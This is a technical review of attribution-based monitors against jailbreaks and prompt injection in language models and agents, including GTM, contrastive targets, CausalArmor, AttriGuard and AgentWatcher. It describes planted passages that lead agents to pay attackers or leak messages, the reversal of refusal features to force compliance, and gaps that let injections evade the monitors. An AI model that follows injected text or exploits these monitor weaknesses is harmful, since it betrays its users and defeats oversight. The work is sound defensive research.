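The cases may not be independent, though. Many jailbreak images are universal, which means the attacker optimises one image to work with many requests. If a single image served for all 520 requests, a mask that happened to cover the right regions could stop hundreds of attacks, and the effective sample would be much smaller than 520. Repeating the comparison with many separately made images would help show whether the advantage is general.

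The choice of requests also seems to matter. GTM let through 10.00% of JPS attacks in the earlier test against CIDER and 20.19% in this one, a difference almost as large as the one between the two targets. All the UltraBreak and JPS comparisons here used Qwen2-VL-7B, and the norm also did best on the Qwen family in Liu and colleagues' tests, so its advantage might be smaller on other models.

The paper also leaves unclear which first-token score served as the baseline. The tables call it "logit", but the paper's formula uses the probability, and the theorem on token alignment is about the log-probability. The probability and log-probability are interchangeable here because their gradients at a given image rank the regions identically. The raw logit could rank them differently because it doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores. If the tables do mean the raw logit, a log-probability baseline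 might have done better or worse than the one reported.

The norm probably beats this baseline on UltraBreak and JPS, at least on this model. That is useful, but it isn't much evidence for Theorem 3.4, since a target can do better than the first token without matching the full text.

### Would a random direction do as well?

GTM may work for a simpler reason than the one its theorem gives. Heavily optimising an image for an attack may make the model extremely sensitive to a few regions. Apart from the background term, all the gradient scores in the proof have the form $\lVert J_j^{\top}v\rVert$ for some vector $v$. If one region's matrix $J_j$ is ten times as large as the others in every direction, that region will rank first for almost any $v$. This would explain why the norm and the first token did equally well on misaligned attacks, and why the norm finds some aligned attacks even though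 the model does not take $h_1$ as input when generating later words.

A simple control would be to replace $h_1$ with a random direction and mask the top 5% again. If that stopped as many attacks, the size of $J_j$ would explain the result, and the choice of the norm would hardly matter. If the norm stopped clearly more attacks, its direction would have to contain some information about the attack.

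Researchers could also test the theorem's conclusion directly, because in an experiment they know the attacker's text. They can compute the gradient of its full log-probability and check how closely the norm's ranking agrees with it. A high correlation across many aligned attacks would be good evidence for using the norm, even if the proof were never repaired. They could also mask the regions that the full-text gradient picks out and count how many attacks still succeed. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether the 24.55% in the aligned test arises because the norm approximates the full-text gradient poorly or because the full-text gradient has the same limit.

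### The cost to harmless images

The appendix shows that GTM noticeably lowers Qwen2-VL-7B's scores, although the main text reports "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, a test of general skill with images. The MM-Vet score falls from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, which has questions about very small objects in high-resolution images, falls from 67.62% to 61.75%. Each drop is about 9% of the original score.

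Zhang and colleagues ran the second test because, when a tiny object holds the answer, the model's reply would depend on just a few regions, which might look like an attack. The loss was about the same as on ordinary images, so they conclude that small objects aren't at special risk. That seems right, but the loss on ordinary images is still a problem for a defence that runs on every query.

Some loss is almost unavoidable with this design. In the removal tests from Liu and colleagues, a score succeeds when blanking out the top-ranked 5% of tokens makes the right answer much less probable. GTM does much the same thing to a harmless image when it zeroes the regions that matter most to the length of the hidden vector. The better the score is at finding what the model relies on, the more harm this does when there is no attack to remove.

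A monitor could use the scores to mask regions only when another detector has flagged the image. Harmless images that the detector cleared would then remain intact, but any attack it missed would reach the model unmasked. The monitor could instead look for images in which a few regions score far above the rest. That would need a cut-off that works across images and prompts, which Theorem 3.4 doesn't provide because it concerns only the order of the regions within a single image.

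## The case for a contrast between two responses

A contrastive target concerns particular words, unlike the hidden-state norm. It compares what the model wrote with a stated alternative, called the foil, so the attribution explains why the model produced one instead of the other. A monitor could use this to find out why the model answered a harmful request instead of refusing it, or why it forwarded a passport number instead of summarising an email.

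*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates the idea with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the most credit to "from", the word just before the prediction. That is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying", the credit went to "dog". When they asked why it wrote "barking" instead of "walking", the credit went to "stop".

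For a chosen token *a* and a foil *b*, the target is the model's score for *a* minus its score for *b*. If *q* is that score, removing part *i* of the input *x* gives

$$S_i=\big[q(a\mid x)-q(a\mid x_{\setminus i})\big]-\big[q(b\mid x)-q(b\mid x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

A part has a positive attribution score if removing it lowers the score of *a* more than the score of *b*. Gradient methods take the gradient of the difference between these two scores instead of a single score.

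### Evidence from grammar and from people

Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, to test whether contrastive scores find the right evidence. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to identify such words in 12 sets of sentences and checked how highly each attribution method ranked them. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked the evidence higher, while the ordinary versions sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. This is encouraging for monitoring because an injected instruction may take effect long after it appears, although BLiMP's sentences are very short.

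Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. With no explanation, they were right 61.38% of the time. Adding a foil to the explanation raised their accuracy from 64.00% to 65.62% with gradient times input, and from 63.12% to 64.62% with a method that erases words. Both gains were statistically significant, but small for a task where random guessing gives 50%.

Later methods explained the same quantity but divided the credit differently. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which calculates how much each input token adds to the logit difference at every layer. It ranked the grammatical evidence higher than gradient and erasure methods did. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced token distribution dynamics,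 which goes through the prompt one word at a time and credits each word with the change in the model's preference for the target over the foil. Feng and colleagues also used it to find and neutralise words in a prompt that would lead to toxic text, which is close to a monitor's job.

These experiments mostly used short prompts with a foil that the researchers already knew. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the same target to mistakes that small language models made on standard benchmarks, including agent tasks with inputs of about 12,000 tokens. In a sample of 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from its wrong token. So contrastive scores can identify influential text in realistic inputs, at least when a good foil exists. The failures were ordinary errors that no attacker had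 tried to cause.

### What cancels

Anything that supports both responses equally drops out of a contrast. When *a* and *b* compete for the same position, their log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which disappears in the subtraction:

$$\log p(a\mid x)-\log p(b\mid x)=z_a-z_b$$

The choice between logits and log-probabilities therefore makes no difference to the contrast, though it can change how an attribution ranks parts of the input when it explains a single token. The contrast also doesn't flatten out as the model approaches certainty, because log-odds have no upper limit.

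For whole responses, the target is log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y′* | *x*), where *y′* is the foil. If the two responses begin with the same words, those words contribute nothing. In the three-part model, the response is "The" followed by the attacker's word, and a natural foil is "The" followed by the harmless word. The two terms for "The" cancel, which leaves the log-odds at the second word, −2*u* + 6*s*. Leave-one-out assigns +6 to the injected text, −2 to the user's request and 0 to the harmless document.

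This is the best result so far. It identifies the injected text, shows that the request opposed the attack and clears the document. Harmless words at the start of the reply also don't dilute the result, because words shared by both responses cancel, whether there are five or only one.

The contrast also helps when an attacker plants the same instruction twice. Removing one copy barely changes the log-probability of the response, but it lowers the log-odds from 10 to 4, so each copy scores 6. This works because each copy adds to the log-odds. If a model responded the same way however often the instruction appeared, removing one copy would change nothing, and each copy would score zero with the contrast too.

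Words after the responses diverge don't fully cancel. Suppose the harmful response returns to the user's task for another 40 words, and each word's log-probability falls by 0.2 when the monitor removes the request. Those words add 8 to the request's score, raising it from −2 to 6, equal to the injection's. A foil with a similar ending would offset most of this increase. The monitor could also stop scoring soon after the responses diverge, if it can detect that the attack has taken effect by then.

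### Refusal against compliance inside the model

Security researchers have used a contrast between refusal and compliance in attribution graphs, which extend attribution to a model's internal workings. To build a graph, researchers replace parts of the network with an approximation made of features that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to expressions of regret. The graph links input tokens, features and possible output tokens, with a score for how much each contributed to the next. Error nodes represent what the approximation doesn't reproduce. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* explores whether such graphs could help secure AI agents.

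Zenity Labs' *Appendix* to that post gives the contrastive example. It uses Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and two requests for a phishing email that differ only in a few closing words about format. The model refused one and complied with the other. The target was the difference between "Certainly", which began the compliant reply, and "I", which began the refusal.

For the refused request, a feature labelled "say I" pushed hardest against "Certainly". Reversing that feature's activation changed the most probable first token from "I", at 91.8%, to "Certainly", at 59.0%, and the model then complied. Reversing a "regret" feature that feeds into "say I" had the same effect. These interventions are good evidence that features in the graph control refusal in this case. Two other features changed the result only when Zenity Labs reversed both, so testing features one at a time would have missed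 them.

The graph did not explain why the few extra words made the model comply. Those words activated features related to lists, but reversing these features left the model compliant. Zenity Labs often found clear features near the input and near the output, but no clear connection between them. This is a serious limitation for a monitor, which has to find the text to remove. The evidence is also limited to a handful of examples on models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

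An attribution can also contrast two prompts instead of two responses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs for 30 pairs of clean and attacked prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Only four attacks succeeded. The best of four measures of how the graphs differed had a correlation of 0.461 with attack success, and switching off the three strongest new features did not restore any refusals.

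The clean prompts often differed in topic from the jailbreak prompts. One pair matched a question about cooking techniques with a request about explosives, so the difference between the two attribution graphs mixed the effect of the jailbreak with the effect of the change of topic. Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem, but the monitor then has to choose which two.

### How the foil changes the ranking

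The cancellation that removes harmless influences can also remove the attack. Suppose that the second word in the three-part model now has four candidates, with these logits:

- the attacker's word: 6*s*
- the harmless word: 2*u*
- a refusal: −7*u*
- a variant spelling of the attacker's word: 6*s* − 0.5

The request lowers the refusal's logit because it is an ordinary request that the model has no reason to refuse. The injected text raises both spellings of the attacker's word equally. With all three parts of the input present, leave-one-out gives these scores for the attacker's word against each foil:

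| Foil | User's request, *u* | Harmless document, *d* | Injected text, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless word | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Refusal | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Variant spelling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The injected text ranks first only when the foil is the harmless word. When the foil is the refusal, the request ranks higher because it did most to stop the model from refusing. When the foil is the variant spelling, the attack disappears from the scores. All three rows are correct, but a monitor should use the foil that matches what the model would have done without the attack. For most prompt injections that is the user's task, and for most jailbreaks it is a refusal.

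Tan and colleagues found that results can be more stable than this. They tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. However, those foils were all meant to be plausible corrections, so the test doesn't cover a foil that answers a different question or one that the attacker has influenced.

### A refusal as the foil

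A refusal is the easiest foil because a monitor can write it in advance. It suits jailbreaks, where the goal is to find the passage that turned a refusal into an answer. But models refuse in many ways. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), about 88% of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals opened with "I can't". The log-probability of that opening separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUC of 0.764, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

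That measurement already combined two versions of "I can't" with different apostrophes. A monitor could extend this to a set *R* of refusals and use the log of their total probability as the foil's score:

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log\sum_{r\in R}p(r\mid x)$$

This would make the result depend less on one phrasing, but it wouldn't help when a reply opens like a refusal and then gives a harmful answer. Wagle and colleagues describe a successful attack in which the reply began "As a responsible and ethical AI language" and then gave technical content. Zenity Labs also found a reply that began "I understand" and then partly complied.

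An attacker may also tell the model how to begin its reply. In one example from Zenity Labs, a document instructed Qwen3-4B to start with "OK" and then answer a sensitive question. Features at the word "OK" in the document contributed strongly to "OK" as the first token of the reply. A contrast between "OK" and "I" could therefore assign a high score to the instruction about the opening, even if another sentence did more to make the model answer. If both sentences are in the same planted passage, a monitor that scores whole passages would still find that passage.

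For prompt injection, a refusal is often the wrong foil. Under token alignment, a contrast at the first token explains only why the model began to answer instead of refusing. In the original three-part model, contrasting "The" with "I" attributes 4 to the request, 0.5 to the document and 0 to the injected text, so the monitor would not flag the attack.

### The response without the untrusted content

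The model can also supply the foil. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a method for tracing answers to retrieved documents. For each generated token that depends on the documents, the method removes them from the prompt, keeps the words generated so far and takes the token the model would write instead. It then attributes the difference in probability between the two tokens, using the full prompt for both. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) had already used this kind of foil to find which earlier sentences a translation relied on.

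A contrast between two responses comes closest to the question a monitor should ask, and it doesn't require knowing the attacker's aim. It identifies both the position to explain and the foil, the alternative token to compare against, because the monitor can look for the first token where the two responses differ. However, the two papers use this contrast to explain citations and translations and don't test it against an attacker.

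Removing all the untrusted content can remove the user's task too. If the user asks for a summary of an email and the monitor deletes the email, the model may reply that there is nothing to summarise. Every harmless sentence that contributed to a normal summary would then have a positive score, because it favoured a summary over that reply. A better foil would be the model's response to a version of the email that keeps its facts and drops anything that reads like an instruction. Methods that re-run an agent on altered content rely on a similar rewrite. An attack that survives the rewrite can affect the foil as well.

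Keeping the generated words fixed can also hide an attack that works through the reply's opening, because the foil for a later word may be the same as the word actually generated. The monitor therefore has to compare the responses where they first differ. It could instead generate a clean response from the beginning, but harmless differences in wording might hide where the attack begins.

### Finding the point where the responses part

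*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) provides direct evidence that the two responses can first differ after the first token. Russinovich rebuilt CachePrune, a defence that uses attribution to find and suppress internal components associated with following injected instructions. CachePrune calculates its contrast at the first token of the response. On gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons before it acts, that contrast was exactly zero across the examples used to set up the defence. The responses first differed 4 to 36 tokens into the model's reasoning.

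When both responses begin with the same token, subtracting its score from itself gives exactly zero for every part of the input. This is easier to handle than the misleading scores that a first-token target gives in the three-part model, because the zeros show that the position is uninformative and the monitor can move on to the next one.

But the first difference between two responses isn't always where the model decides to obey. When an injection changed a detail of an otherwise legitimate action, Russinovich found that the model first quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. The attacker's value appeared a median of about 1,300 characters into the response. In a replay of attacks written by people, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it in 73% of the failures that Russinovich examined. A contrast at the start of the quotation could therefore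 give the injected text a high score whether the model goes on to obey or decline, so the monitor would also need to explain that later choice.

Choosing the next most likely token at the point of difference removes the need to generate a clean response, but the token may be a variant of the attacker's word. Tan and colleagues avoid this by taking the highest-ranked alternative that puts the response back on a correct course. If the model's ten most likely tokens don't include one, they look at a stronger model's top ten, and if that fails they choose a token by hand. They also require a logit difference above 1, so that small numerical errors don't determine the result.

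This rule gives cleaner comparisons, but often no comparison is possible. Tan and colleagues could not find a valid foil for 37% to 68% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and they needed four language models and human checks to locate the first wrong token. A monitor may find a foil more easily, because a model that can do the user's task without the injection can often supply a good response. But the manipulated response may be harder to correct, since the injected text is still in the prompt and could redirect the model a few words later. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing phrases or steps instead of single tokens, which would suit attacks that unfold over several words.

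Of these methods, CachePrune comes closest to a contrastive target tested under attack. Russinovich's version cut the attack success rate from 51% to 1% when Llama-3-8B answered short questions. On gpt-oss-20b, it cut the rate only from 70.0% to 46.3% on one set of injections and from 64.7% to 39.7% on another. The models and tasks differ, so the weaker result can't be attributed entirely to gpt-oss-20b's longer reasoning. These results also measure whether suppressing internal components stops an attack, not whether the method can find the text that caused it.

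Evidence for the refusal foil is limited to small demonstrations on harmful prompts, and evidence for the no-context and next-token foils comes from ordinary text. Researchers could usefully insert known injections into documents and use the response to the original document as an ideal foil. They could check how highly the contrast ranks the injected passage, then repeat the test with foils that a monitor could obtain without knowing where the injection is. If the passage ranked much lower with those foils, the main problem would be finding a foil, and better ways of dividing the credit would do little to solve it.

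## The case for the tool call

A contrastive target needs a foil, and good foils are hard to find because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If the model is an agent, a monitor can avoid much of this problem by explaining what the agent does instead of what it writes. An agent acts through tool calls. Each call names a function, such as one that sends money, and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient and the amount. With the action target, the attribution explains a proposed call.

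The main argument for explaining the tool call is that the harm happens there. He et al. attribute each proposed call and ignore the text around it, because they want to stop attacks that misuse tools. An attacker can also fill that text with plausible reasons for the call. In one of their examples, a planted passage presents the theft of a company's Slack messages as part of a routine audit. The call sends the messages to an outside address, however well the agent justifies it.

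A monitor can also score a call before the software runs it. Since a call is usually much shorter than a full reply, fewer harmless words dilute its score.

### How CausalArmor scores a call

CausalArmor, the system from Kim and colleagues, applies leave-one-out to calls with side effects, which they call privileged. Calls that only search or read go ahead unchecked unless the operator adds them to the list. For a privileged call *Y*, the monitor works as follows:

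1. It separates the user's request *U* from the untrusted spans, treating each tool result as one span.
2. A smaller model computes the log-probability of *Y* with everything present, then without the request, then without each span in turn. It can process all these versions as one batch.
3. The monitor divides each drop in log-probability by the number of tokens in *Y*, which gives the scores $\bar\Delta_U$ and $\bar\Delta_S$.
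4. It flags every span for which $\bar\Delta_S>\bar\Delta_U-\tau$, where τ is a margin that the operator sets.
5. If it flags anything, it has those spans cleaned, blanks out the agent's later reasoning and asks for a new call.

With the default margin of zero, the monitor only checks whether a span outscores the request, so dividing the scores by the call's length makes no difference. The division matters with other margins, because a margin of 0.1 per token is a total margin of 1 for a ten-token call and 10 for a hundred-token call.

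To apply the rule to the three-part model, we treat its two-word output as the action. Dividing the whole-response scores by two gives 1.05 for the injected text, 0.22 for the request and 0.004 for the harmless document. The rule correctly flags the injected text but not the harmless document. It would flag the document only if τ were above about 0.22.

Explaining the tool call means applying the sequence target to a short and dangerous piece of output, so it keeps some of that target's weaknesses. In the two-copy version of the model, where two tool results contain the same instruction, each copy scores only 0.009 and the rule flags neither. Kim and colleagues argue that an attack spread over several spans usually has one decisive passage. That seems right for an instruction split into parts, but it doesn't cover complete copies. They suggest scoring groups of spans as future work.

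With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the defence stopped most attacks when the scoring model had more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all when it had more than 12 billion. The comparison can't show whether the small scoring model's scores match the agent's, because the agent's scores weren't available.

### What the results say about the target

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The table gives results for an attack disguised as an important message from the user. The PromptArmor defence uses a language model to clean every tool result. Times are relative to running with no defence.

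| Agent | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success | Time on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 32.5% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 0.6% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 0% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 0% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 5.1% | 1.00 |
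| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.22 |

PromptArmor stopped just as many attacks without any attribution. Attribution seems to help decide when to clean, which saves time and leaves more harmless content intact. That is valuable because most of an agent's work involves no attack. With CausalArmor, the two stronger agents still did six or seven percentage points worse on harmless tasks. That is only about six or seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, so chance may account for some of the loss, but it is larger than you would expect from the paper's claim to preserve utility.

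Much of the security therefore depends on the cleaning. In the published procedure, the agent's new call runs without a second check, so an instruction that survives the cleaning can still succeed.

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds within *T* steps:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds})\le T\,|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here β is how strongly the agent prefers the user's action over any malicious one when the cleaned content is absent, measured in log-probability, and γ is the further advantage that the cleaned content gives to the user's action. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that the cleaning works, and the attribution scores don't appear in the formula, so the result gives no reason to prefer this target over another. Kim and colleagues also measure the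 size of $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}$ by counting malicious tools, but a single payment tool allows an enormous number of malicious calls, one for each wrong recipient and amount. If each counts as a separate action, the limit can easily exceed 1, and it then places no constraint on the probability.

### Reasoning that outlives the injection

Cleaning a document doesn't undo what the agent has already concluded from it. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that reads a landlord's notice about a rent increase. A passage planted in the notice claims that the file is only a preview and that the agent must pay to unlock the rest. The agent writes in its reasoning that it needs to do this, and looks up past transactions to prepare. Even with the passage removed from the file, the agent rereads its reasoning and makes the payment.

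Blanking out the reasoning that follows the flagged span prevents this. The agent then replans from the user's request and the cleaned notice, and turns to updating the rent. Averaged over all models and attacks, removing this reasoning reduced attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 74.6% to 75.1%, so the removal doesn't seem to hurt ordinary work.

The same reasoning can also interfere with detection. CausalArmor removes one span at a time to compute its scores, but leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in place. If that reasoning already contains "I must send the payment", the payment stays probable without the planted passage, and the passage scores close to zero. The attribution stops at the model's own words and doesn't reach the passage that led to them. Blanking out the reasoning doesn't prevent this, because CausalArmor does it only after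 it has flagged something.

It also matters whether the target includes the reasoning that accompanies the call. Kim and colleagues divide by length partly because *Y* contains generated reasoning as well as the call. Including the reasoning lets the monitor measure the injection's effect on it, but long stretches of harmless reasoning would dilute the score. Scoring the reasoning and the call separately would show which of them the injection affected.

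### Running the agent again without the commands

AttriGuard, from He and colleagues, starts from a different quantity, called the control effect. For a proposed call *c*, it is

$$CE(c)=\log p(c)-\log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where *p* is the probability that the agent makes the call given everything it has read, and $p^{(0)}$ is the probability when the outside content keeps its facts but loses its power to steer the agent. A planted command that makes a payment much more probable has a large control effect. An account number that the agent needs for a legitimate payment should have a control effect near zero, because the number stays in both versions. Leave-one-out would remove it along with everything else in the tool result.

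Nobody can perfectly remove the commands from a document. He et al. point out that a monitor can't start by finding the words that made a particular call likely, since those words are what it is trying to discover. AttriGuard therefore rewrites all outside content in the same way, whatever the proposed call. It first turns code-like structures into plain sentences, then turns direct commands into third-person descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending the report. An optional third step weakens claims that one action is necessary for another.

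The agent then runs again on the rewritten content. AttriGuard keeps all the agent's past actions unchanged and has it generate only the next one, which is teacher forcing applied to actions. Otherwise, small harmless differences between the two runs would build up until their calls no longer matched. The drawback is that past actions include the agent's earlier reasoning. In the landlord example, the agent would read a cleaned notice on the second run, but also its own earlier statement that it had to pay. The payment call might then persist for the same reason it persisted after CausalArmor's cleaning.

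AttriGuard has no access to the model's probabilities, so it checks whether the model proposes the same call in a second run. If the second run doesn't use the same function, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the function and arguments both match, it allows the call. If only the arguments differ, another language model compares the two calls in light of the user's request and decides whether to allow the original.

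Survival is a rough substitute for the control effect. He and colleagues set the models to pick the most probable token every time. Suppose the agent has only two possible calls, and rewriting the content lowers the probability of one from 0.51 to 0.49. That call disappears, although the control effect is only 0.04. If its probability instead falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the call survives, although the control effect is 0.50, about twelve times as large.

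### AttriGuard's results

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped every attack in four static sets, whose wording doesn't adapt to the defence, with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, an average of 16.9% of these attacks succeeded with Gemini and 15.5% with Llama. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions without letting outside content influence the plan, also stopped every attack. But with Gemini it completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.4% for AttriGuard. AttriGuard runs the agent twice, which roughly tripled the time per task, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama.

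He and colleagues also changed one part of the defence at a time, using GPT-4.1-mini and an attack that poses as the user and lists the available tools:

| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (first two rewriting steps) | 70.6% | 67.0% | 0% |
| First rewriting step only | 76.5% | 69.6% | 12.2% |
| All three rewriting steps | 67.6% | 67.4% | 0% |
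| Calls must match exactly | 64.7% | 63.0% | 0% |
| No instruction to group independent calls | 67.6% | 64.3% | 0.4% |
| Agent acts on the rewritten content | 61.8% | 54.3% | 0% |

The percentages in the first column are consistent with only 34 harmless tasks, so the default differs from the next-best secure version by a single task. The attack columns are consistent with 230 cases and are more informative. When the agent acted directly on the rewritten content, it completed about 29 fewer tasks under attack than with the default. This supports using the rewritten content only as a check, because rewriting also damages details that the agent needs.

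The most important step converts commands into descriptions, which cut attack success from 12.2% to zero. He et al. attribute this to a loss of steering power. However, the rewriting model is also prompted to delete any message addressed to the AI assistant, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary detection and removal of injections, the approach AttriGuard is supposed to replace. Converting commands without deleting anything would separate the two effects.

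AttriGuard did less well on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where average attack success with GPT-4.1-mini fell from 87.9% to 40.4%. This benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack. He and colleagues say that in many cases the user had asked for that use. Allowing those calls would be correct, but without a count of them it is hard to know how many of the remaining successful attacks were real failures of the defense.

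### Using the action to choose what to read

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, use attribution only to choose which text a second model should read, since detectors of injected instructions work less well on long contexts. AgentWatcher feeds the context and the proposed action into a model and averages the attention that the action's tokens give to each token of the context. For context token *i* and action tokens *j*, the score is

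$$v_i=\frac{1}{LH|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}_{l,h}(i,j)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* is the number of attention heads in each layer and |*a*| is the length of the action.

Single tokens are noisy evidence because models tend to gather information about a passage at a few tokens, such as full stops, which then receive unusually high attention. AgentWatcher finds the ten-token window with the highest average score and keeps it with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three separate windows, or 630 tokens in all. Building the passage around the peak makes it less likely that an injected instruction will be cut in half, which can happen when text is divided at fixed points.

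The second model receives these passages, a summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. Under one rule, an instruction doesn't count if it leads to a tool call that the task needs. The model briefly explains its decision and copies out any injection it finds.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to 1% for one attack and to zero for another, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. It cut success from 24% to 4% on the basic attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and from 31% to 2% on WASP, which tests web agents. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 48.3% of harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues found that no other defence among the nine they compared combined low attack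 success with reasonably good performance on AgentDyn. Each check took 8.2 seconds, so they recommend running it only for risky actions.

These results support the whole system more than they support the action target. On AgentDojo, the second model did about as well when it read the entire context. The model can also flag text unrelated to the action. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had only proposed to look up some dates, but the model flagged an instruction to send money in the selected passages. This is useful, since the payment might have come next. But AgentWatcher checks whether the selected text contains an injection, not whether the injection caused the call.

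### Attacks that need no call

If an attack changes only what the agent tells its user, there may be no tool call to explain. AttriGuard excludes such attacks from its scope and gives the example of a biased review of a paper. A false summary could also persuade users to make a bad payment themselves. Most ordinary jailbreaks also leave no tool call to explain, because their goal is the harmful answer itself. AgentWatcher is more flexible because it can treat a final answer as the action and score it the same way it scores a tool call.

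Some calls also contain text that matters as much as the action. An injection might leave an email's recipient unchanged but add an advertisement to its body. The agent still makes the call the user wanted, with only some of the words in one argument changed.

### Changed arguments

An altered argument is harder to catch than an extra call. As He and colleagues note, restricting an agent's tools doesn't help when the attack uses a tool that the task already needs. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. Attacks that redirected a required call, for example by changing the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. *MetaPI* tested other defences, so its result shows a general difficulty but doesn't measure a weakness in these three systems.

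The three-part model shows why a score for the whole call can miss an injected argument. Suppose a payment call contains five ordinary tokens that depend on the user's request, followed by the attacker's account number as a single token. With the earlier figures, the request scores 2.30 in total, or 0.38 per token, and the injected text scores 2.11, or 0.35 per token, so CausalArmor's default rule doesn't flag the injection.

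A margin of 0.05 would fix this example, but longer calls need larger margins. With twenty ordinary tokens, the request scores 0.44 per token and the injected text 0.10, so the margin would have to exceed 0.34. In the original two-word example, a margin that large would also flag the harmless document. Dividing by length therefore doesn't produce a single margin that works for every call.

Scoring each argument of a tool call separately avoids the dilution, just as explaining only the suspicious part of a reply does. But many harmless arguments also come from tools, and scoring them separately would make those tools look more suspicious.

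### Influence is not permission

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Influence Is Not Authority*. A user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent needs her account number. In one version the user supplies it, and in the other a banking tool does. The payment is the same, and the user has authorised it both times. They built 24 such pairs and computed a CausalArmor-style score, which is the support from the user's request minus the support from untrusted content. A lower score looks more like an attack.

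Moving the needed value from the user to the tool made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. The score fell by an average of 1.18 with a Llama model and 1.01 with a Gemma model. Replacing the authorised action with one the user hadn't authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, lowered the score by only 0.53 and 0.46. A harmless change in where the value came from therefore had about twice the effect of an actual violation. With a threshold set to avoid all false alarms, the Llama scores caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions and the Gemma scores caught 18.

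The leave-one-out scores are faithful here because the tool did determine the account number, but they don't show whether the user allowed it to. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in MetaPI, where a biller is allowed to set the amount on a bill but the sender of an unrelated email is not. Removing the bill could lower the probability of the payment as much as removing the email.

The practical damage may be smaller for CausalArmor than these numbers indicate. Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct its score because the code they needed was unavailable. Also, a flag in CausalArmor leads to cleaning instead of a block, so if the cleaning keeps Alice's account number, the payment can still go ahead after a short delay.

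AttriGuard should handle this case better, because its rewriting is meant to keep facts such as account numbers. In the audit, however, it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. AttriGuard lets a call through if the second run reproduces it exactly, which happened in 138 of 240 unauthorised trials and 70 of 240 authorised ones. These were repeated trials of 24 cases, and the difference in blocking could be due to chance. A live test on 14 tasks was more encouraging. When the context contained text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it.

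Ahad and colleagues also found that AgentWatcher could usually separate authorised from unauthorised actions when the outside text was consistent with the user's request. It flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, including those that correctly ignored the conflicting text. In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on reduced attack success from 16% to zero and task completion from 60% to 28%.

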